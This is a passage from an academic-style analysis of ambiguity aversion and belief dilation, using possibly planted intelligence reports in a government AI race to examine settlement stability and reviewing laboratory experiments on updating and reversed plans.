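In the urn example, the government knew that the monitors told the truth. Governments in an AI race would often have to act on leaks, intercepted messages and test results that a rival may have planted. Such news can leave an ambiguity-averse party less sure of its position whatever its content, and a party that expects this may prefer not to hear the news.

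### A report that may be planted

Suppose a government knows that its chance of winning the race is exactly 1/2. It is waiting for an intelligence report with one of two findings, "ahead" or "behind". A genuine report correctly identifies the side that will win, and a planted one gives the opposite answer. The government knows only that the chance of the report being genuine, λ, lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and that it does not depend on who will win. Bayes' rule then gives:

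P(win | "ahead") = 0.5λ / (0.5λ + 0.5(1 − λ)) = λ

P(win | "behind") = 0.5(1 − λ) / (0.5(1 − λ) + 0.5λ) = 1 − λ

The chance of winning was exactly 1/2 before the report and could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 after it, whichever of the two findings the report gives.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) named this phenomenon dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. It occurs when, whatever news arrives, the range of probabilities for an event after the news strictly contains the range before it. People usually expect evidence to narrow the range, and *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* quotes Seidenfeld's later description of dilation as the opposite of that more familiar shrinking.

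The range widens because the report is informative about the race for every value of λ except 1/2, but the government does not know in which direction. If it were sure the report was pure noise, its chance of winning would stay at 1/2.

A party can distrust a source without its beliefs dilating. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes a party with a single prior that gives weight τ to the source's stated accuracy and weight 1 − τ to some other account of where its reports come from. Suppose τ is 1/2, and on the other account the report would appear with probability 0.1 whoever was winning. If the source claims to issue the report with probability 0.8 when the government is winning and 0.2 when it is losing, the report raises the government's chance from 0.5 to 0.75. If the claimed probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, the ratio is the same but the chance rises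 only to 0.6, because a report that is unlikely on the source's own account arouses more suspicion. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. Such a party discounts the report but still ends up with one probability, so it has no reason to refuse a free report.

### What each rule does with the report

The government can also accept a fixed-share settlement worth 0.4, on a scale where winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The settlement stays on offer after the report.

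| Rule | Before the report | After either finding | Most it would give up to cancel the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | Races (0.5) | Settles, because racing is now worth 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | Races (0.5) | Settles, because racing is now worth 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Recursive multiple priors | Settles, because racing is already worth 0.2 | Stays in the settlement | 0.1 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule | Races (0.5) | Keeps racing, now worth 0.4 | 0 |

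At signing, the first two parties plan to race whatever the report finds, because that is worth 0.5. Always settling is worth 0.4, and racing after one finding but settling after the other is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. Once they read the report, however, they settle whatever it finds. In the last column, they are assumed to foresee this reversal.

The recursive party, whose set of priors follows Epstein and Schneider's method, applies a separate λ to each finding. In its worst case, λ is 0.2 if the finding is "ahead" and 0.8 if it is "behind". Its worst-case chance of winning is therefore 0.2 overall, although it knows that the chance is 1/2. It would race if no report were due.

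Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the party keeps only the priors that support its original choice. After "ahead", those are the priors with λ of at least 0.4, and after "behind", the priors with λ of at most 0.6. Racing is then just as good as the settlement, so the party can keep to its original choice. The drawback of this consistency is that the party's opinion of its source depends on what the source has just reported.

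### Why maximum likelihood updating discards nothing

Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the priors that made the news most likely. Here it keeps them all, because the probability of "ahead" is 0.5λ + 0.5(1 − λ), which is 1/2 for every λ, so the finding is no evidence about the reliability of the report. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) prove this in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* for bets on an urn with equal numbers of two colours, and illustrate it with the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. An ambiguity-averse person who uses either rule should therefore value the bet less after any message. In their experiment most ambiguity-averse people did not change their valuation, but the theory still matters for a government that follows either rule. The two families of rules between these extremes, Kovach's thresholds and relative maximum likelihood updating, also keep every prior.

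The rules agree only when the odds are exactly even. Suppose the government knows that its chance of winning is 0.51. A finding of "ahead" is then slightly more likely if the report is genuine, so under maximum likelihood updating the government keeps only λ = 0.8 and raises its estimate of its chance to 0.81. A finding of "behind" is slightly more likely if the report is planted, so the government keeps only λ = 0.2, disbelieves the report and again raises its estimate to 0.81. If the known chance is 0.49, it lowers its estimate to 0.19 after either finding. Full Bayesian updating gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.8 in all of these cases.

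This sensitivity can break a fixed-share settlement. A party that updates by maximum likelihood, with a 0.51 chance of winning the race and a share worth 0.6, plans to stay whatever the report finds. Always racing is worth only 0.51, and racing after just one of the findings has an even lower worst case. But after either finding, the party values the race at 0.81 and leaves. Kovach's rule avoids this jump with any threshold up to about 0.97, because the finding was almost equally likely under every prior.

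### Where doubt holds a party and where it drives it out

Return to exactly even odds and full Bayesian updating. Consider any option that is worth a if the government is going to win and b if it is going to lose. Before the report, the option is worth (a + b)/2. After either finding, its worst case is

(a + b)/2 − 0.3 × |a − b|

The penalty grows with the gap between the two results. Racing has the largest possible gap, and so the largest penalty. Any settlement that was at least as good as racing before the report therefore remains so afterwards, which means that this kind of doubt about who is ahead cannot make a party leave a settlement to race.

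News of unknown reliability can push a party towards a steadier option. Suppose the government has signed a transfer settlement worth 0 to it if it wins and 1 if it loses, and a third power offers it a separate guaranteed deal worth 0.4. At signing, the settlement is worth 0.5, so the government plans to stay. Once the report arrives, staying is worth 0.2 whichever finding it contains, so the government reverses its preference and takes the separate deal.

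A rival could exploit the same effect in bargaining. Without the report, the rival has to offer more than 0.5 to keep the government out of the race, but after a report of doubtful origin, any offer above 0.2 is enough. The rival only has to make sure that nobody can tell whether the report is genuine, whatever it finds. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that published models of persuasion and of mechanism design (the design of rules for group decisions) depend on listeners reacting to ambiguous messages in this way.

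Later news can also break a settlement that a party accepted out of doubt. Suppose the same source, with the same unknown λ, issues a second report. If the two findings agree, the range widens from 0.2–0.8 to about 0.06–0.94, and the government is even less willing to race. If they disagree, they cancel under every prior and the chance returns to 1/2. Racing is again worth 0.5, so the government gives up its share, worth 0.4. This incentive break is like the one that followed the inspectors' finding of even odds.

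Reports can also reduce ambiguity if the government's own odds are unknown. One of Shishkin and Ortoleva's examples can be adapted to a government with two theories of its rival. In the first, the rival is strong, the government's chance of winning is 0.3, and 70% of leaks are genuine because the rival has little to hide. In the second, the rival is weak, the government's chance is 0.7, and only 30% of leaks are genuine because the rival is bluffing. An "ahead" report brings the chance to 0.5 under both theories. A full Bayesian party that signed a settlement for a share worth 0.4, when its worst case in the race was 0.3, now leaves because that worst case has risen to 0.5, as it would have planned. A "behind" report increases ambiguity, moving the chance to 0.16 under the first theory and 0.84 under the second.

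### Paying not to learn

For an expected-utility party, free information is never harmful. Without the information, the party picks the option with the highest expected utility. With it, the party could still pick that option whatever it learned and get the same expected utility, so choosing the best option after each finding cannot do worse. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good each worked out versions of this result, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with it.

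The second step fails for an ambiguity-averse party, because the choice it will later consider best may be worse by its present standards. The government that races now but will settle after either finding expects to end up with 0.4 if the report arrives and 0.5 if it does not. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 to stop the report, while a naive government would give up nothing.

If the government could be sure that the report was right more than 60% of the time, it would race after "ahead", settle after "behind" and do better than without the report. With λ between 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the report adds 0.05.

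The report can be harmful even when it is never worse than a coin toss. Let its reliability λ lie between 0.5 and 0.9. After "ahead" the government races. After "behind" it settles, because racing has a worst-case value of 0.1. This policy's worst-case value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 without the report, so the government would give up 0.05 to avoid hearing it. An expected-utility party with any single λ in that range would lose nothing by listening.

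In the urn example, a government that signed because a stalemate would be good has no reason to change its mind if the monitors report nothing. It would therefore give up as much as 1/12 to prevent even a true report, the same amount it would give up for a device that bound it to stay, because either would keep it in the settlement.

### Inspectors as a source of news

A government can't refuse to be informed and still keep the rest of the settlement. Under a transfer settlement, someone has to establish who is ahead before anyone owes compensation. The threat of retaliation that Abraham and colleagues rely on also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. The inspectors who make a settlement enforceable therefore produce the news that can lead an ambiguity-averse party to abandon it.

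The urn example shows how a government might weigh the two effects. Suppose that without inspectors a rival that got ahead would hide its lead and withhold compensation with a known probability c. If the rival's chance of getting ahead is r, the settlement is then worth 2/3 − cr, which is lowest at r = 5/12. With inspectors, the rival always pays, but their report makes the government leave, so the settlement is worth 7/12. The government prefers to do without inspectors when

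2/3 − (5/12)c > 7/12, or c < 1/5

The government would rather tolerate a rival that cheats up to one time in five than receive a report that it would react to badly. Above one in five, it has no reason to sign with or without inspectors. A deposit slightly larger than 1/63, forfeited if the government leaves, would restore the full value of 2/3 with inspectors present. The order in which negotiators settle these terms may therefore matter, since a government might reject inspection alone but accept it with a deposit.

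A rival would find this refusal hard to interpret, because a government that intends to cheat also turns inspectors away. The rival could test the motive by proposing inspectors who report only to its own side. A government that fears its own reversal worries about what it will learn, so it should not mind these inspectors, while a government with something to hide would mind them more than any others.

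### Whether refusing information is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs are reasons not to treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. The planted report supports their argument. A naive government that starts with the settlement, worth 0.4, pays 0.01 to exchange it for the race and then, whatever the report finds, pays another 0.01 to get it back. Like the government that paid two fees in the urn example, it ends up worse off than if it had kept the settlement, whoever would have won the race.

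Foresight prevents this loss, but the government then ends up with 0.4 when it would prefer to race. It can do better only by blocking the report or binding itself.

Siniscalchi replies that information keeps its positive value under ambiguity, and that a person who refuses it is trading that value against the value of commitment. This account fits the government's case. If the government could bind itself to any plan, the report could not hurt it, because racing after both findings would still be available at 0.5. The whole fee of 0.1 therefore comes from its inability to commit. The account also explains why the government welcomes a report that it knows to be right at least 70% of the time.

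The reply works less well for a recursive party. Suppose such a party has no settlement on offer and must race. A report can't change anything it does, yet it values the race at 0.2 if a report is due and at 0.5 if none is, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to cancel the report. Lack of commitment can't explain this, since the party has no later choice to make. A defender would have to say that living with ambiguity is unpleasant in itself, or fall back on Epstein and Schneider's distinction between a party's set of priors and what it believes possible.

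Explaining the fee does not justify the reversal either. No single value of λ makes both findings bad news. If the report is usually planted, "ahead" is discouraging and "behind" is encouraging, and if it is usually genuine, the opposite holds. A government that settles whichever finding it receives has assumed λ = 0.2 in one case and λ = 0.8 in the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's second complaint seems fair here. They argue that the theory's "beliefs" lack a useful notion of updating and so differ from what economists normally mean by the word.

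Siniscalchi could answer that the government only ever receives one finding. A minister who has just read "ahead", from a source that may be feeding her false reports, has no reason to consider how she would have interpreted "behind". This reasoning is consequentialist, and anyone who accepts it will see no mistake in her decision. The objection has more force against a standing policy. If an intelligence service adopts the rule "settle whichever way the report comes out", its policy does not use the report, and by the government's own standards that policy is worse than racing.

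Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. People have learned to be wary where somebody may be manipulating the odds, and they misapply this habit in the laboratory, where nobody is. In an AI race the suspicion would often be justified, so there is less reason to dismiss caution there as an error. But this doesn't justify the reversal, because a government that ignores the report still wins with probability 1/2, whatever a rival does to the report. Fear of manipulation is a reason to disregard the report, but the government that settles lets a possibly planted document change its decision.

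Neither Bayes' rule nor the demand for a single probability determines which λ the government should adopt, and its best choice depends on λ. With λ = 0.5, it should ignore the report and race. With λ = 0.7, it should settle after "behind", and with λ = 0.3, after "ahead". Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant more generally that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Their criticism shows that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks over time, but not that a government with no good grounds for any λ would choose better by inventing one.

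Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest another possible explanation for their results, that people choose when to take information in. A person might follow full Bayesian or maximum likelihood updating but decline to process a message that would only make matters worse. Shishkin and Ortoleva know of no theory that develops this idea. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have proposed an updating rule designed to exclude cases in which all news is bad news, but its formula does not apply to Shishkin and Ortoleva's set-up.

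### The same dispute among philosophers

Philosophers have debated similar cases involving imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief that cover a range instead of a single number. Adam Elga argued in a 2010 paper that rational credences must be sharp. He imagined two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second swaps the two payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both seems irrational. Yet someone whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and who uses maxmin expected utility, values each bet at −$5 and would refuse either one if it came alone.

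The example is less damaging to a maxmin party that knows both bets are coming. If it takes the first, it will want the second, because the pair removes the uncertainty and is worth $5. It can foresee this, so it takes both. Elga's objection still applies to offers that come as a surprise. Two agreements that each look too risky but together would guarantee a gain could both fail if a government considered them one at a time.

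In 2016, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele described a conflict between two claims that both look compelling: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence before a decision, and that a rational person may have imprecise beliefs. The planted report is an example of this conflict, but its severity depends on the person's decision rule as well as her beliefs. Maxmin expected utility requires the government to settle after either finding. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. After either finding, the range includes chances of winning above 0.4, where racing is best, and below 0.4, where settling is best, so this rule allows both.

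A government that follows the permissive rule can keep to its plan to race, so it doesn't need to pay to avoid the report. But the rule doesn't require it to keep to that plan, so even a rival that knew its beliefs exactly could not tell whether it would settle.

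## Laboratory experiments on changed plans and updating

Governments seldom publish their plans, but in a laboratory researchers can record a person's plan, announce some news and ask the person to choose again. The subjects promise nothing to anyone, so they have no reason to announce a plan they don't intend to carry out, which rules out incentive breaks. The experiments below date from 2000 to 2022.

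### A hedge that disappears

Bleichrodt and colleagues ran their test in Rotterdam in 2018 with 157 subjects. They first measured each person's attitude to ambiguity with a bag of 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow, in a mix that another participant had chosen in secret. Subjects could win €10 by betting on one colour, and then again by betting on a pair of colours. Red had a known chance of 33%, and blue and yellow together had a known chance of 67%. The 51 people who chose both of these bets counted as ambiguity-averse. Another 66 were neutral, 12 sought ambiguity and 28 gave mixed answers.

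A second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same unknown mix of colours among the odd cards as among the even ones. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because each blue card fewer among the odd cards means one more yellow card among the even cards. Naming red for both wins on 66. Neither plan involves any ambiguity, and the hedged plan's chance of winning is half a percentage point higher, worth 5 cents on average.

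The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again. If the card is odd, blue wins on anywhere from 1 to 67 of the 100 odd cards, while red still wins on 33. The announcement is accurate and favours no colour, but it leaves the subject with only one of two bets that made sense only together. It undermines the hedge in the same way that the monitors' report undermined the transfer settlement.

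Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 22 had chosen a hedged plan. After the announcement, 17 of those 22 (77%) switched to red and 4 (18%) kept to their plan. Among the ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen a hedged plan, only 2 (10%) switched to red. Across all plans, 47% of the ambiguity-averse subjects violated dynamic consistency, compared with 21% of the neutral ones. Some of the neutral subjects' violations are probably harmless, since a neutral subject loses nothing by swapping blue for yellow.

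Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested consequentialism, the principle that possibilities already ruled out should not affect a choice. They checked whether subjects chose the same way after the announcement as they had with the first bag, where they had no earlier plan to follow. The two groups hardly differed, with 26% of ambiguity-averse and 21% of ambiguity-neutral subjects violating it. Ambiguity-averse subjects abandoned their plans about twice as often as they violated consequentialism.

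Another 43 subjects, whose choices bear on fixed-share settlements, named red for both odd and even cards, which costs 5 cents. Eighteen of them were ambiguity-averse and stayed with red after the announcement. Red has the same known chance of winning before and after the news, so, like a fixed share, it never depends on two unknowns offsetting each other. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these subjects found red easier to understand than the hedge. Negotiators might also prefer a settlement whose value they can see without working out an offset, and the laboratory result suggests that such a choice would be easier to keep.

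The subjects did not know that a second choice was coming. Their plan covered the contingency, since they had named a colour for each parity, but they had not expected to learn the parity before the colour. On Hill's account, people who expected to learn everything at once would not contradict themselves by choosing differently after partial news. Because the second choice was a surprise, the subjects also could not plan around a change of mind. And the experiment shows reversals only where little is lost by them. By the subjects' own earlier standards, switching to red lowered the chance of winning by half a percentage point. The government that abandons the transfer settlement in the urn example loses a twelfth of the difference between a good result and a bad one, about seventeen times as much.

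Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest larger stakes for future experiments, but warn that a larger penalty for ambiguity aversion could lead some ambiguity-averse people to make choices that look neutral or even ambiguity-seeking. They also argue that if the stakes had been too small to matter, the choices would have looked random, which they did not.

### Whether people see it coming

Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort had studied a similar question in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (2012). They asked subjects to imagine receiving news about a draw, and separated ambiguity-averse from ambiguity-neutral subjects partly through unpaid questions about how strongly they preferred one bet to another. Bleichrodt and colleagues used real announcements and inferred attitudes from paid choices. Despite these differences, 73% of subjects satisfied consequentialism in each experiment.

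The gap between the two experiments' rates of dynamic consistency depends on how one counts the subjects who named red for both parities. In the Rotterdam experiment, 66% of subjects were consistent with them included and 39% without them, which is close to the 32% that Dominiak and colleagues found.

In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2020) gave 58 subjects a task in which they knew from the start that news would arrive and that they could respond to it. They watched a transparent machine blow around 20 balls (4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow), which moved too fast to count. In each of 60 rounds they divided a budget of tokens among the three colours, knowing that the colour of one ball would determine which tokens paid. They then learned one colour that the ball was not, lost their tokens on that colour and could redistribute the rest.

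He then fitted four models to each person's choices. An expected-utility maximiser and a resolute person both carry their first allocation through, but ambiguity affects only the resolute person's allocation. A naive person makes the first allocation as if it were final and then changes it after the news. A sophisticated person also changes course, but foresees this and chooses the first allocation accordingly, which is called consistent planning. Naive and sophisticated people therefore make different first allocations, so the data can in principle distinguish them.

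On a strict statistical test, 48% of the 58 subjects were expected-utility maximisers, 31% were sophisticated, 16% were naive and 5% were resolute. Georgalos reports that only 5% of the subjects who departed from expected utility were dynamically consistent, but the three resolute subjects were 5% of all 58 subjects and 10% of the 30 who departed from expected utility.

| Experiment | News | Group | Share that kept to their plans |
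|---|---|---|---|
| Dominiak and colleagues | Imagined | Ambiguity-averse | 14.5% |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Real and unexpected | Ambiguity-averse | 17.6%, or 53% if naming red twice counts |
| Georgalos | Simulated and expected | Everyone who departed from expected utility | 10% |

In all three experiments, few people who react to ambiguity stick to a plan after news removes its hedge. The results support Siniscalchi's approach, in which preferences can change and people may or may not plan for the change, more than updating rules that keep every plan optimal.

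The split between sophisticated and naive subjects matters more for a settlement than the small number of resolute ones. A sophisticated signatory would bind itself or decline to sign, whereas a naive one would sign and then leave. By Georgalos's strict test, sophisticated subjects outnumber naive ones two to one, but the classification is fragile because it depends on which equation best fits a person's allocations, and the average differences in fit are small. A looser test classifies 34% of subjects as sophisticated and 21% as naive. When Georgalos allowed for people whose taste for risk changes between the two stages, 17% of subjects fitted this model best, and the sophisticated share fell to 24% and the naive share to 14%. Of the 30 people who departed from expected utility, only 16 were ambiguity-averse, and the other 14 liked ambiguity.

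The experiment also gave subjects 60 rounds of practice. A government signs a major settlement only once or twice, so the share of subjects who learned to anticipate their own reactions may overstate how likely a government is to do so.

### Which priors people keep

Full Bayesian updating protects a fixed share and can undo a transfer settlement, while maximum likelihood updating did the reverse in the examples above. It therefore matters to a negotiator which rule people follow, but the experiments on changed plans give little evidence about this. In the Rotterdam design, the card is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the mix of colours, so the announcement is no evidence about the mix. Both rules therefore keep every prior and predict the switch to red. Georgalos shows that the two rules also make the same predictions in his task.

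Michèle Cohen, Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues compared full Bayesian updating with maximum likelihood updating in 2000, using an Ellsberg urn in which subjects learned that one colour had been ruled out. Subjects followed full Bayesian updating more often. But the researchers did not pay subjects according to their choices, and they assumed something close to consequentialism, as Georgalos points out. Dominiak and colleagues, who also tested consequentialism, found support for full Bayesian updating too.

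Roberta De Filippis and colleagues came to a different conclusion by studying how people learn from one another. Each subject estimated a value after seeing an earlier participant's estimate, then revised it after receiving a private signal. Subjects gave the signal about as much weight as Bayes' rule implies when it agreed with their first estimate, and more when it disagreed. De Filippis and colleagues suggest that subjects had no single view of how sensible the earlier participant was. In their account, a contradictory signal led subjects to drop the more favorable views, as a version of maximum likelihood updating predicts.

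The two sets of results may both be right, because the tasks differ in what people are uncertain about. Ruling out a colour doesn't make the information about an urn less trustworthy, but people have reason to trust another person's judgement less when their own evidence contradicts it. News in an AI race would often create this second kind of conflict. A government whose own data showed it in front might discount inspectors who reported a close race, and keep only the beliefs under which it was winning. Discarding beliefs in this way leads a party to abandon a fixed share it had planned to keep.

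None of these designs both offers subjects a choice between a guaranteed payment and an ambiguous gamble and then shows them the result of a test of known accuracy. The prediction that full Bayesian updating protects a fixed share therefore rests on the proof and on indirect evidence about which updating rule people use.

### What more information does to ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity aversion might fade as a race goes on and both sides learn more. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, tested the effect of learning on 64 finance students, who traded options on companies newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The companies were anonymous and had no trading history, so the students began with nothing to judge them by and then received information about past returns.

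Baillon and colleagues separate two departures from expected utility. The first is pessimism. An expected-utility maximiser's values for a bet on an event and a bet against it, each on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to 1, and the shortfall from 1 measures pessimism. A person who values the bets on red and on black from urn B at 0.3 each has a shortfall of 0.4. The second is likelihood insensitivity, which means responding too little to differences in probability and treating most uncertain events as similarly likely.

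More information reduced the students' insensitivity but left their pessimism unchanged, so they moved towards expected utility without reaching it. After Baillon and colleagues corrected for both tendencies, the students' underlying probabilities were close to market data.

These two results have opposite implications for whether a settlement lasts. A signatory that stays as pessimistic as it was at signing will keep undervaluing the race, which makes it more likely to keep to a fixed share. But as its reports accumulate, it will also respond more sharply to evidence that it is ahead. A favourable test in the fifth year could then do more to make it leave than the same test in the first.

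Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, reviews other studies of learning and finds that they conflict. In one, seeing samples did not reduce violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. In another, people's sensitivity to ambiguity fell as the samples grew but never disappeared. Ert and Trautmann found that sampling reversed the usual pattern, so that people avoided ambiguity when the chance of winning was low and sought it when the chance was high. Moreno and Rosokha found that subjects roughly followed Bayes' rule when they knew how the experimenters had filled the urn, and gave new information too much weight when they didn't. If governments behave like the subjects in this last study, they will overreact to early results in a race whose odds nobody knows.

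### News that may be false

The planted report in the earlier example should make every ambiguity-averse party value the race less, whatever its content. Shishkin and Ortoleva tested this at Princeton in 2019 and analysed data from 89 students. Subjects first put a money value on a bet that paid $20 if they guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. For another such urn, a computer then named a colour for the ball. Whether this message was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. Subjects then chose a colour and valued the bet again.

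Shishkin and Ortoleva measured ambiguity aversion by comparing how much subjects valued a bet on the 50–50 urn and a bet on an urn of unknown composition. The typical ambiguity-averse subject valued the bet on the unknown urn $2.50 less. If a subject regards the bag of chips the same way as the unknown urn, she should lower her valuation by about the same amount after the message under either full Bayesian or maximum likelihood updating, because the message makes her chance of winning as uncertain as the mix of chips.

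| Attitude to ambiguity | Prediction of both rules | Valuation fell | No change | Valuation rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (35 people) | Falls | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral (37 people) | No change | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking (17 people) | Rises | 12% | 29% | 59% |

The median change in valuation among ambiguity-averse people was zero, and the average was a fall of 56 cents. More averse people were no more likely to react, and an apparent link between aversion and the size of the fall depended on two outliers. The ambiguity-seeking group reacted as predicted, but errors in the first valuation could have produced part of this pattern, because Shishkin and Ortoleva used that valuation to calculate both the attitude to ambiguity and the change.

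Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules fit these results. Under these rules, an ambiguity-averse person keeps to the plan that avoids ambiguity and ignores the message, while an ambiguity-seeking person uses it. But the rules don't fit the Rotterdam results, where most ambiguity-averse people with a hedged plan dropped it. Both experiments involve dilation. For someone who named blue for odd and yellow for even, the announcement turns a known 33.5% chance of winning into anything from 1% to 67% if the card is odd, and anything from 0% to 66% if it is even. People responded to dilation in Rotterdam but mostly ignored it in the other experiment.

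The difference may lie in how easily people can set the news aside. A message that is equally likely to be true or false seems uninformative, and a subject who ignores it still has an even chance. In Rotterdam, subjects had to choose one colour from a set of 100 cards, a choice almost identical to the one they had already made with the first bag, and they gave the same answer. None of these experiments tests this explanation. If it is right, accurate news that gives signatories a simple new choice would endanger a settlement more than rumours would.

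It would also limit the bargaining trick described earlier, in which a rival uses a dubious report to lower the share a government will accept. Most ambiguity-averse subjects did not lower their price, but about a third did, and a rival can't know in advance which kind of government it faces.

Doubt about a source had a wider effect in an experiment that Epstein and Halevy report in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (2019). The signals were always informative, but one group of subjects did not know how informative. An urn held either nine red balls and one black or the reverse, with equal chances. The experimenters made a second urn by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to the same mix, then showed subjects one ball from it. For 68 people they added five of each colour. The other 86 knew only that they had added either none or 45 of each. If they added none, seeing a red ball raises the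 chance of drawing red from the first urn from 50% to 82%. If they added 45 of each, it raises the chance to just 53%.

Epstein and Halevy found the winning probability at which each subject considered an ordinary lottery as attractive as the bet, before any signal and after each of the two possible signals. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the two later values should average out to the first. This was approximately true for 47% of subjects when they knew how many balls the experimenters had added, and for 31% when they didn't. Among subjects who made no outright mistakes, such as raising their estimate after bad news, the shares were 64% and 40%.

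The people who stopped following Bayes' rule erred in both directions. The share whose values after the signals were too low on average rose from 14% to 27%, and the share whose values were too high rose from 23% to 33%. Ambiguous news therefore made people less predictable but not generally more cautious. Shishkin and Ortoleva mention a related experiment by Yucheng Liang, in which people underreacted to signals of uncertain accuracy, and more so when the news was good. On that evidence, a side that received a doubtful report that it was ahead would be slow to act on it.

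### Guessing from ambiguous messages

Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, came closest to testing a reversal caused by unclear language. Their 119 subjects in Mannheim and Düsseldorf guessed a random number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer they came. A computer sent them one of three messages. One meant that the number was below 50. The other two divided the upper half at a known threshold, for example 86, but a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition decided which message meant "50 to 86" and which meant "above 86".

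Before seeing a message, the best plan is to guess 75 after either of the two upper messages. Because the guess is the same after both, its average error is 12.5 however the computer assigned them. Once one of these messages arrives, a cautious person considers the worst case for that message alone. If the number lies above 86, a guess of 75 is wrong by 18 on average, so she guesses 80, which has an average error of 13 in either interval. This improves her worst case but is a slightly worse choice by the standards of her original plan.

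Kellner and colleagues varied the threshold and found that guesses followed it, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any number on display. To separate out anchoring, they gave subjects similar tasks in which the threshold carried no information. They concentrated on the 48% of subjects who reliably gave correct answers to questions that involved no ambiguity. Among the ambiguity-averse people in that group, each extra point on the threshold moved the guess by about 0.13 points beyond the effect of anchoring, compared with about 0.4 under full maxmin behaviour. There was no reliable effect among ambiguity-neutral people.

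The result supports a milder version of the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The estimate of 0.13 is only about twice its standard error. When subjects knew that half the balls were red, which removes the ambiguity, the estimate was still 0.10. This second estimate is not reliably different from zero, but it is not clearly different from the first either.

Kellner and colleagues suggest that their findings can be reconciled with those from Princeton if people ignore only signals that have no value when judged in advance. Their own messages always revealed whether the number was above or below 50, so a person who ignored them would have lost useful information. If they are right, an intelligence report that mixed solid facts with ambiguous ones would be more dangerous to a plan than one of wholly doubtful origin, because ministers would have to read it for the facts.

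### Whether people refuse information

In theory, an ambiguity-averse party may pay to avoid news it expects to react to badly. Shishkin and Ortoleva let subjects choose between valuing a bet without a message and valuing it with a message and a prize up to $5 larger or smaller. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects, 51% were indifferent to the message, 37% accepted it only in return for a larger prize, and 11% would give up some of the prize to get it. The 37% is weak evidence for the theory, because 43% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects also wanted compensation, which the theory doesn't predict. Some people may just dislike complicated messages.

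Christopher Kops and Illia Pasichnichenko reached the opposite conclusion in 2020, in an experiment that Kellner and colleagues describe. Subjects chose between two options and received a dilating signal either way. The signal affected only the second option, which paid slightly more whatever happened. Subjects nevertheless preferred the first option, giving up money to keep ambiguous news out of their decision. When they could also avoid the signal altogether, they preferred that.

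The Princeton subjects stated a price for a message, while Kops and Pasichnichenko's subjects chose between two prospects. People may find it easier to avoid an option that news could spoil than to put a price on avoiding the news. If so, a government that feared its own reactions to inspectors' findings might choose a settlement in which those findings didn't affect what it was owed, such as a fixed share, rather than refuse inspectors outright.

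The broader studies in Bricet's review also have mixed results. Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser found that people passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn and chose a risky one, even when learning would have removed the ambiguity completely. Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li found that people strongly preferred information that settles a question entirely. In other experiments, some people paid for information that could not change their decision, while others were so confident in what they already knew that they bought too little.

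### From students to signatories

These experiments show that preference reversals happen. People with money at stake wrote down a plan, received accurate news that gave them no reason to think differently about the colours, and changed their minds. The theory predicted who would do so, and 77% of ambiguity-averse people with a hedged plan did, against 10% of ambiguity-neutral people. Historical cases can't provide evidence this good because the plan isn't recorded.

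Only 32% of the Rotterdam subjects and 39% of the Princeton subjects were ambiguity-averse, and only 26 of the 157 Rotterdam subjects (17%) abandoned a hedged plan for the known colour. These percentages can't be applied to governments. Nobody has measured how averse a cabinet or a company board is to ambiguity. The experimenters also designed the choices to bring out reversals, with options so close in value that a slight dislike of ambiguity could decide between them. A settlement that leaves each party far better off than racing would not be such a close choice.

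Larger stakes could reduce reversals by making people think harder, and experts could catch mistakes that a student would miss. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment by Kellner and colleagues, ambiguity aversion was linked to reversed plans among the subjects who were best at probability, while among the others the threshold's influence was unrelated to their attitude to ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues chose finance students because they would understand options, and those students were as pessimistic after receiving more information as before. A competent analyst who works out the worst case correctly would tell a minister that the hedge has gone, so expertise could also lead to reversals.

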